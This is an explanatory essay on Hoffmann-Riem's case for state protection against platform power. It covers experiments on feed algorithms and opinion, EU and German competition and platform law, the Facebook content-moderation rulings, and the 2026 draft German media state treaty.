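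Hoffmann-Riem attributes to others the assumption that users are in a "filter bubble", where they see mainly what fits their existing views. He himself says that companies deliberately influence how people take in information in order to affect what they use and buy, and that this can also shape values and emotions. How well this influence works probably depends on whether people have other sources, such as traditional media and personal conversations. He thinks wider effects are possible, such as a more fragmented society, and calls for more research.

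He says these techniques can be used to influence how people vote. His example is bots, accounts run by software, in the campaign before the 2016 Brexit referendum. Bots can share posts in large numbers and make an opinion look like the majority view, so that people who disagree keep quiet. He does not claim that bots decided the referendum. Elsewhere in the book he is less careful and writes that the platforms' power is aimed at lastingly influencing public opinion, a claim that would require evidence about the companies' intentions.

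### What experiments with feeds have found

*Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions form and spread, describes two of the first large experiments, both on Facebook and Instagram. In one, researchers showed users less content from politically like-minded sources, and in the other they reduced the number of reshared posts. Neither change made users' opinions less polarised. A third experiment, during the 2020 American election, replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one and also found no effect on political attitudes. These studies needed the cooperation of Meta, which owns both platforms.

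Gauthier and colleagues worked without the platform's help. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of accounts they followed. About three quarters of the 4,965 people who completed the study had used the algorithmic feed before, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

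Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved opinions in a conservative direction. On an index of all questions about policy and current events, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of a group of 100 to about 55th place. For example, about 25 per cent of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The effect came mainly from Republicans and independents. Neither party loyalty nor hostility between the parties' supporters changed measurably.

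Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The researchers explain this by saying that people who try the algorithmic feed start following conservative activists and keep following them afterwards. This could also explain why the earlier studies on Facebook and Instagram found no effect, since they only removed an algorithm people already used. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. Only about 1,200 participants were in this group, and the finding concerns one platform at one time.

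Other researchers have changed the ranking themselves. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes a ten-day experiment on X in 2024 with 1,256 participants. A browser extension moved posts with anti-democratic or hostile partisan content up or down their feeds, and their feelings towards the opposing party became colder or warmer by about two points on a 100-point scale. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit, with 1,433 people in one of the groups. Three of the ten planned outcomes, including polarisation, changed significantly.

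The evidence is strongest on what platforms show people. On X, posts from news organisations made up 27 per cent of the chronological feed but only 11 per cent of the algorithmic one, which gave more space to activists. The algorithm therefore shows users less of the traditional media that Hoffmann-Riem hopes will act as a counterweight. The results fit the idea of a filter bubble less well, because the algorithm also raised the share of conservative posts in the political content that Democrats saw, from 5 to 9 per cent.

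Evidence that feeds change political views is newer and more mixed, and the effects are small. It supports the claim that a ranking can shift opinions on current issues, but not that platforms decide elections. Gauthier and colleagues did not measure votes. They mention a separate study in which support for Trump fell slightly among people who stopped using Facebook before the 2020 election, but the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. All of these results on feeds and voting come from American users or American elections, and the effects may differ in a country with strong public broadcasters.

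In its broadcasting judgments, the German Constitutional Court acted on the risk of damage that would be hard to reverse. A lawyer trained on those judgments therefore does not need proof that platforms have changed an election. The experiment on X gives this reasoning some support, because the effects of switching on the algorithm may persist after people switch it off.

### Competition law and the Digital Markets Act

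Hoffmann-Riem argues that legislators largely failed to regulate digital markets while they were forming, and that this delay is now a great obstacle. General competition law applied, but lawmakers had not designed it for platforms, and no worldwide competition law exists for companies that operate worldwide. The European Commission did impose three fines on Google, totalling €8.25 billion. Germany's competition statute did not make clear until 2017 that a service can form a market even if users pay no money for it.

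In 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, used the law to protect users' choice. It objected to Facebook's terms, which allowed people to use the network only if they also let the company collect data about them from Instagram, WhatsApp and other websites. The Federal Court of Justice backed the authority in interim proceedings in 2020. Hoffmann-Riem welcomed the step but noted that it left the basic conditions for building market power in place.

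Under Section 19a of the competition statute, in force since January 2021, the Bundeskartellamt first establishes that a company has "paramount significance for competition across markets", considering its finances, its access to data and how far other businesses depend on it. It can then forbid specific practices, such as favouring the company's own products or making it hard to move data to a competitor. By the end of 2024 the authority had placed Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft in this category, and the Federal Court of Justice upheld its decisions on Amazon and Apple.

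The rule has also changed some practices. In 2023, for instance, Google promised to give users more choice over whether it combines their data from different services. Such promises bring quick results, but Hoffmann-Riem warns that companies may exploit their power to the full if they expect to end proceedings with a commitment instead of a heavy penalty.

The EU's Digital Markets Act, which he knew only as a draft, sets similar rules for "gatekeepers", large platforms through which businesses reach their customers. Its main obligations have applied since March 2024. A year later, the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for preventing app developers from directing customers to cheaper offers elsewhere, and Meta €200 million for making users choose between paying and allowing it to combine their data. *Commission publishes 2025 report on the Digital Markets Act implementation* (European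 Commission, 2026) lists both decisions as the year's results. The Commission demanded that Meta offer a free version that uses less data, which shows that a fee alone does not make the exchange fair.

On 23 July 2026 Google received its first penalties under the Digital Markets Act, totalling €890 million, over its search results and its restrictions on developers in the Play Store (Stanciuc, *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*, 2026). In its decision on search, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), the European Commission found that Google ranked its own services for shopping, flights, trains and hotels above those of other companies. The fine for this was €460 million, or 0.13 per cent of Alphabet's turnover (Rijo, *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, 2026), although the Act allows up to 10 per cent. For a company of this size, the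 order to stop favouring nine of its services probably matters more than the fine. Stronger penalties would also be politically difficult, since even these fines risked worsening tensions with the United States (Digital Journal, *EU fines Google €890 million, risking U.S. fury*, 2026).

Assessments of the Act's first two years differ. The European Commission's *Review highlights Digital Markets Act remains fit for purpose* (2026) credits it with giving users more control and businesses new opportunities. For example, phone users can now install apps from other companies' stores. But dig.watch's *European Commission publishes first Digital Markets Act review* also records continuing enforcement problems. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, accuses the Commission of not using the Act's full potential. A month after its favourable review, the Commission's own *Annual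 report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) still described the internet as "dominated by the few".

Even with better enforcement, these rules would address only part of Hoffmann-Riem's concern. He points out that competition law is not meant to prevent manipulation or secure a variety of opinions, although a working market can help indirectly. For example, ranking hotels more fairly does not change which political posts people see. The Digital Markets Act requires WhatsApp to let its users exchange messages with people on other services. It does not require the same of social networks, although this would make it much easier for users to leave a feed they dislike.

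## What must the state do about private power, and does his argument hold?

Competition law does little to secure a variety of opinions, so Hoffmann-Riem looks to the constitution for a further basis. Hoffmann-Riem (2022), in *Recht im Sog der digitalen Transformation*, his book on law and digitalization, argues in four steps:

1. People are free only if they have the real conditions for using their freedom. Nobody can communicate alone, so he describes this freedom as one that people exercise through and with others.
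2. A few companies now control some of these conditions. They can observe their users, steer what users do and decide who sees what.
3. Fundamental rights give the state tasks as well as limits, and one of these tasks is to protect freedom against private threats.
4. Legislators and courts must therefore shape the relations between companies and users so that users remain free.

The third step follows from settled case law since the *Lüth* judgment. The second step is an empirical claim, better supported for the companies' control over access and visibility than for their influence on opinions. The Federal Constitutional Court endorsed it in November 2019, when it wrote that powerful private companies often have a decisive say over public opinion and participation in social life. But that case concerned a magazine's online archive, so the judges did not have to examine any social network.

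Most of the disagreement is about the fourth step. Someone can accept that the state has a task and still doubt that it must do much more than it already does.

### The guarantor state

German lawyers call a state a guarantor state (*Gewährleistungsstaat*) when it leaves services to private providers but stays responsible for an outcome that serves the public. The model comes from the 1990s, when Germany privatised its post and telephone services and wrote this responsibility into Article 87f of the Basic Law. Hoffmann-Riem thinks the state has this responsibility even without such an article, because it follows from the fundamental rights together with the principles of democracy, the rule of law and the welfare state. He wants the European Union to see itself as a "guarantor union" too.

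The guarantor state normally works through rules on structures and procedures. If these leave people unprotected, it has a fallback responsibility (*Auffangverantwortung*) to deal with the consequences itself. For example, it might first require or subsidise broadband in a remote valley, and build the network itself only if no company does. Hoffmann-Riem applies the idea to people who lose their jobs to new technology and to risks to the formation of public opinion.

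The second application is harder because an official can measure whether broadband has reached the valley but has no comparable way to measure whether public debate has failed. A government could therefore declare a failure because it dislikes what people are saying. The fallback responsibility needs an independent body to judge when it applies. Hoffmann-Riem proposes independent supervision of digital services, though not specifically for this purpose.

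### How far fundamental rights bind a company

Hoffmann-Riem relies on the Basic Law's indirect effect on private parties and does not want users to invoke it against Facebook as they would against the police. But he thinks indirect effect can be very strong. He quotes the Constitutional Court's 2011 *Fraport* ruling, according to which indirect effect can bind private parties as strictly as the state, especially if they grow into a role that the state traditionally held.

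Fraport, which operates Frankfurt airport, had forbidden a woman to hand out leaflets against deportations there without its permission, and the Court decided in her favour. However, public bodies held most of Fraport's shares, so fundamental rights bound the company directly. The Court did not need the sentence about private parties to decide the case.

Later decisions bear more directly on platforms. In 2018 the Court held that football clubs which open their stadiums to everyone may not exclude a fan without an objective reason. In May 2019 it ordered Facebook to unblock the page of a small far-right party, Der III. Weg, until the European election. The judges said that a duty of equal treatment might also apply to social networks, depending on the network's dominance and purpose, how much people rely on it, and the interests of the operator and others. But they called the question unsettled,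 and the order was only provisional. In its November 2019 ruling, the Court added that a company's obligations may "come close to or even equal" the state's if the company becomes similarly dominant or provides the framework for public communication.

Hoffmann-Riem expects the courts to go further in this direction, but not to bind companies directly. He argues that binding them directly would have serious consequences for the whole legal order and that the constitution does not require it. How much a company owes its users should depend on how much power it has and how it uses that power. A platform that selects posts or manipulates its users, particularly one with no comparable alternative, owes more than a service that passes on messages regardless of content or sender.

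The distinction between direct and indirect effect matters even if the resulting obligations can be the same. Under indirect effect, the company keeps its own fundamental rights, which a court must weigh against the user's. The company can also make rules by contract, whereas the state needs a statute to restrict speech.

### His remedies for communication

His main instrument is regulated self-regulation, in which companies or associations make their own rules and the state ensures that they also serve the public. For example, the media authorities cannot sanction online publications for breaching journalistic standards if those publications submit to the German Press Council's code and complaints procedure.

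The Network Enforcement Act of 2017 applied a similar approach to social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany. They had to remove obviously criminal content within 24 hours of a complaint and other criminal content generally within seven days. They could refer cases to a recognised self-regulation body and had to publish reports every six months. According to Hoffmann-Riem, Parliament left the decisions to the companies to avoid being suspected of censorship itself.

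Hoffmann-Riem admits that self-regulation by technology companies has so far done little for outsiders. A code written by an industry association may serve only the industry, so he suggests that the law set requirements for such codes and give users' representatives a role in writing and monitoring them. He also takes an idea from investment law, where companies can be liable for false statements in a prospectus. A platform that publishes principles for its own conduct could likewise be liable for ignoring them.

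He mentions a 2014 proposal by the European Parliament to separate search engines from their owners' other commercial services, as a way to make platforms that shape opinion more independent. The state could also provide for a non-commercial search engine, perhaps under public law, or support platforms committed to a variety of opinions. This resembles Germany's approach to broadcasting, but public broadcasters already had an audience when private stations arrived, while a public search engine would have to win users from Google.

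In media law, he welcomes the Interstate Media Treaty, an agreement among the German states in force since November 2020. Among other things, it requires information intermediaries to disclose the main criteria by which they select and rank content, and forbids them to discriminate systematically against journalistic content. He considers the treaty a sensible start but far from sufficient, and doubts that its many categories of service will work in practice.

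Hoffmann-Riem does not want to apply all the requirements for broadcasting to social media, because the two have different functions. He thinks the need for rules should grow with the influence of social media on the variety of opinions. This avoids deciding whether a network is more like a television station or a newspaper, but it makes the case for regulation depend on evidence about influence, and that evidence is still mixed.

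Finally, he wants better redress against the rules that companies make. Maximilian Schrems won his cases on data transfers to the United States, but Hoffmann-Riem regards such individual successes as exceptions. He proposes letting associations sue over the use of algorithms and letting judges examine secret algorithms without revealing them to the other side.

### A deleted post and a suspended account

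Suppose a dominant network deletes a woman's post about migration and suspends her account for thirty days. The post is offensive but lawful.

She cannot simply sue for a violation of her freedom of opinion, because she is dealing with a company. But she has a contract with the network, and under the Civil Code, standard terms are void if they unreasonably disadvantage the other party, contrary to good faith. Her freedom of opinion becomes relevant through this provision.

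The Federal Court of Justice applied the clause in two Facebook cases on 29 July 2021. Facebook had deleted users' hostile remarks about migrants as hate speech. The judges weighed the users' freedom of opinion against Facebook's freedom to run its business. They accepted that Facebook may prohibit even lawful posts for objective reasons, but required the fair procedure described earlier, with notice, an explanation and a chance to reply. Facebook's terms did not provide for this, so the relevant clauses were void and Facebook had to restore the posts.

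The woman would therefore win if the network's terms lacked such a procedure, but she would probably lose if the network had followed a proper one and applied a reasonable rule consistently. The rulings protect her against arbitrary treatment but do not give her a right to say on the network everything she may say in the street.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which Hoffmann-Riem knew only as a draft, has applied in full since February 2024 and has largely replaced the Network Enforcement Act. It gives her several further steps:

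- The network must tell her why it deleted the post and suspended the account, at the latest when the restrictions take effect.
- She has six months to complain to the network free of charge, and the network may not leave the decision to software alone.
- She can turn to a certified dispute settlement body, usually at little or no cost. Its decision is not binding.
- She can still go to court at any point.

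The network must also consider users' fundamental rights when it applies its terms. Unlike the Federal Court of Justice, the Act does not require the network to hear her before suspending the account. Since the Act is meant to harmonise the rules across Europe, German courts may soon be unable to require such a hearing.

If the network leaves the post online but deliberately shows it to fewer people, it must give reasons for that too. But if the algorithm merely favours other posts, she has no decision to contest, although the effect on her may be the same. The Act deals with this through general duties. Platforms must explain the main criteria of their recommendations. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that does not rely on user profiles, and assess and reduce risks to freedom of expression and public debate. These duties are close to system protection,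 since they do not depend on any one user noticing what has happened.

### Objections to a protective state

Platforms have fundamental rights too, including freedom of occupation and property. They can also argue that arranging other people's posts is a form of speech, as a newspaper editor's work is. The US Supreme Court largely accepted this argument in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) for feeds that reflect a platform's own content rules. Hoffmann-Riem replies that the law may limit these freedoms to protect the rights of others. The Facebook rulings show how a court can impose such limits without denying either side's rights.

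The comparison with newspapers also has a weakness, because a newspaper is responsible for what it prints, whereas a platform is generally not liable for illegal posts until it knows about them. epd medien's *Medienwissenschaftler Andree* (2026) reports on a debate in Frankfurt on 1 December 2026, where the media scholar Martin Andree demanded that platforms be liable for the content they distribute. The media lawyer Georgios Gounalakis replied that such liability would destroy their business model. If platforms depend on not being liable in the way publishers are, they can hardly claim all the freedom that publishers have.

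A more serious worry is that the state may end up steering speech through the companies. Under the Network Enforcement Act, companies faced fines if they systematically failed to remove criminal posts, but no comparable penalty for removing lawful ones. A cautious company would therefore delete too much, and no official would have to answer for the decision. Hoffmann-Riem recognises this danger and finds it problematic for freedom of opinion that the Court of Justice of the European Union left the first decision about removing search results to Google.

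The best defence is to distinguish rules on procedure from rules on opinions. A duty to give reasons and hear complaints protects left-wing and right-wing users alike, and the Digital Services Act gives users a remedy if a platform wrongly deletes a lawful post. Some pressure remains, because the Act also lets national authorities name "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports of illegal content platforms must prioritise, though platforms still decide each case. Hoffmann-Riem's argument is therefore more convincing for procedural safeguards than for duties to remove or promote particular content.

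A duty to protect is also hard to enforce in court, because legislators have wide discretion. The Constitutional Court normally finds a breach only if the state has done nothing, or if its measures are plainly unsuitable or fall far short of what is needed. It found one in December 2021, because Parliament had not protected disabled people against discrimination if intensive care beds ran out. But with the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and the Media Treaty in force, a user could hardly show a comparable failure over platforms.

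Hoffmann-Riem hopes to strengthen the state's duty to protect with the Court's climate ruling of March 2021, which required the state to consider people's future freedom. He argues that concentrated digital power can also restrict future freedom in ways that are hard to reverse, though he concedes that the Basic Law has no clause on digitalization like its clause on the environment. The comparison has another weakness. The complainants in the climate case won because the Climate Act itself allowed so many emissions before 2031 that drastic restrictions might become necessary afterwards. The Court did not find a breach of the duty to protect, and no German statute distributes platform power over time as the Climate Act did with emissions.

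Broadcasting law offers him better support. In December 2020 Saxony-Anhalt blocked an 86-cent increase in the monthly broadcasting fee, and in July 2021 the Constitutional Court put the increase into effect itself. The Court can therefore enforce a positive duty under Article 5. But the public broadcasters brought that case, and they have their own right to adequate funding. No one has a similar right to a varied social media feed. Users can still rely on indirect effect in ordinary civil cases, where a judge does not have to wait for Parliament. The objection therefore limits what they can demand from the legislature more than what they can demand from a company.

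The last objection is that national law has little power over global companies. Hoffmann-Riem largely agrees and would prefer international agreements. Until these exist, he relies on the size of the European market, which foreign companies do not want to leave. Companies that must follow European rules in Europe may find it simpler to follow them elsewhere too. California, Virginia and Brazil have also borrowed from European data protection law. He thinks national rules can still serve as experiments that others can learn from.

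The Court of Justice has since made such experiments harder. In November 2023 it ruled for Google, Meta and TikTok, which had challenged an Austrian law on communication platforms. All three have their European headquarters in Ireland, and the EU's directive on electronic commerce bars a member state from imposing general obligations on services based in another. This leaves most platform regulation to the EU, which can be slow. The European Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. The fine concerned misleading verification badges, the advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not the ranking of posts.

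### The draft media treaty of 2026

The Länder are now trying to do more themselves. In September 2026 they published a draft of the second part of the Digital Media State Treaty. According to *Marktmacht von Big Tech begrenzen* (2026), an article in Menschen Machen Medien, the magazine of the trade union ver.di, the draft could lead to platforms' businesses being separated. Platforms might have to open their advertising sales or the distribution of content to other companies. One in five search results or items in a feed would have to be journalistic. taz's *Staatsvertrag zu KI-Plattformen* (2026) reports that the Länder also want to regulate providers of AI-based information systems.

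Much of this matches Hoffmann-Riem's ideas, particularly the separation of businesses. The quota for journalism is a positive order as the broadcasting judgments use the term. It would nearly double the share of posts from news organisations that researchers found in American users' algorithmic feeds on X. However, someone has to decide what counts as journalism, so the quota also brings back the danger of steering speech.

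The draft would also replace Germany's rules on media concentration, which centre on television, with a test for the whole "market of opinions", including the press, platforms and AI providers. Under the procedure described in Menschen Machen Medien's *Medienaufsicht regelt* (2026), a new council of five experts and five representatives of the media authorities would first calculate a company's advertising and sales revenue in Germany. If this revenue exceeded a threshold, currently €4 billion, the law would presume that the company has predominant power over opinion. The company could rebut this before the directors of the media authorities or a smaller decision-making chamber. The test would apply to single companies as well as to mergers.

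Less of a company's revenue would count if it contributed to variety. For a television company that broadcasts a regional programme or gives airtime to an independent producer, only half would count, so revenue of €6 billion would count as €3 billion and the company would stay below the threshold.

Gounalakis, who chairs the commission that now reviews media concentration, says that hardly any private media company in Germany earns €4 billion and that the large technology platforms also earn far less. He would rather follow competition law, under which, according to epd medien, the authority must approve media mergers if a company earns more than €500 million a year in Germany. He has an interest in the dispute because the new council would replace his commission and have less power. His claim about the platforms is difficult to check because Alphabet and Meta do not publish their German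 advertising revenue in their annual reports.

The result may depend on which revenue counts, because the draft also refers to income from journalistic content, and a platform that earns its money from advertisements beside holiday videos may have little of that. The Länder have not yet settled the €4 billion figure either. But if Gounalakis is right, the test would not cover the companies that made a reform necessary.

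He also objects that revenue alone is too limited a measure of power over opinion, and that the Constitutional Court requires the state to prevent such power before it arises. Hoffmann-Riem's own criteria support the objection about revenue, because they concern how a platform selects content and whether its users have alternatives, and a company's revenue shows neither. A lower threshold would bring more companies under review, but the authorities would still need these criteria to judge them.

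The media lawyer Jan Christopher Kalbhenn told Menschen Machen Medien that the new supervisory structure would make decisions faster and more legally secure without endangering the authorities' independence, although the experts would no longer act as a counterweight. Christoph Schmitz-Dethlefsen, the ver.di board member responsible for media, supports the draft but doubts that the authorities will enforce it, because cases against companies like Google and Meta take years.

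The Austrian case raises a further difficulty, because the treaty would impose general duties on companies based in Ireland. The Länder can point out that the E-Commerce Directive leaves room for measures to protect media pluralism, but they would probably have to defend this argument in court. All sixteen Länder must also ratify the treaty before it can take effect, and Menschen Machen Medien reported in September that uncertainty about forming a government in Saxony-Anhalt had reduced the treaty's chances.
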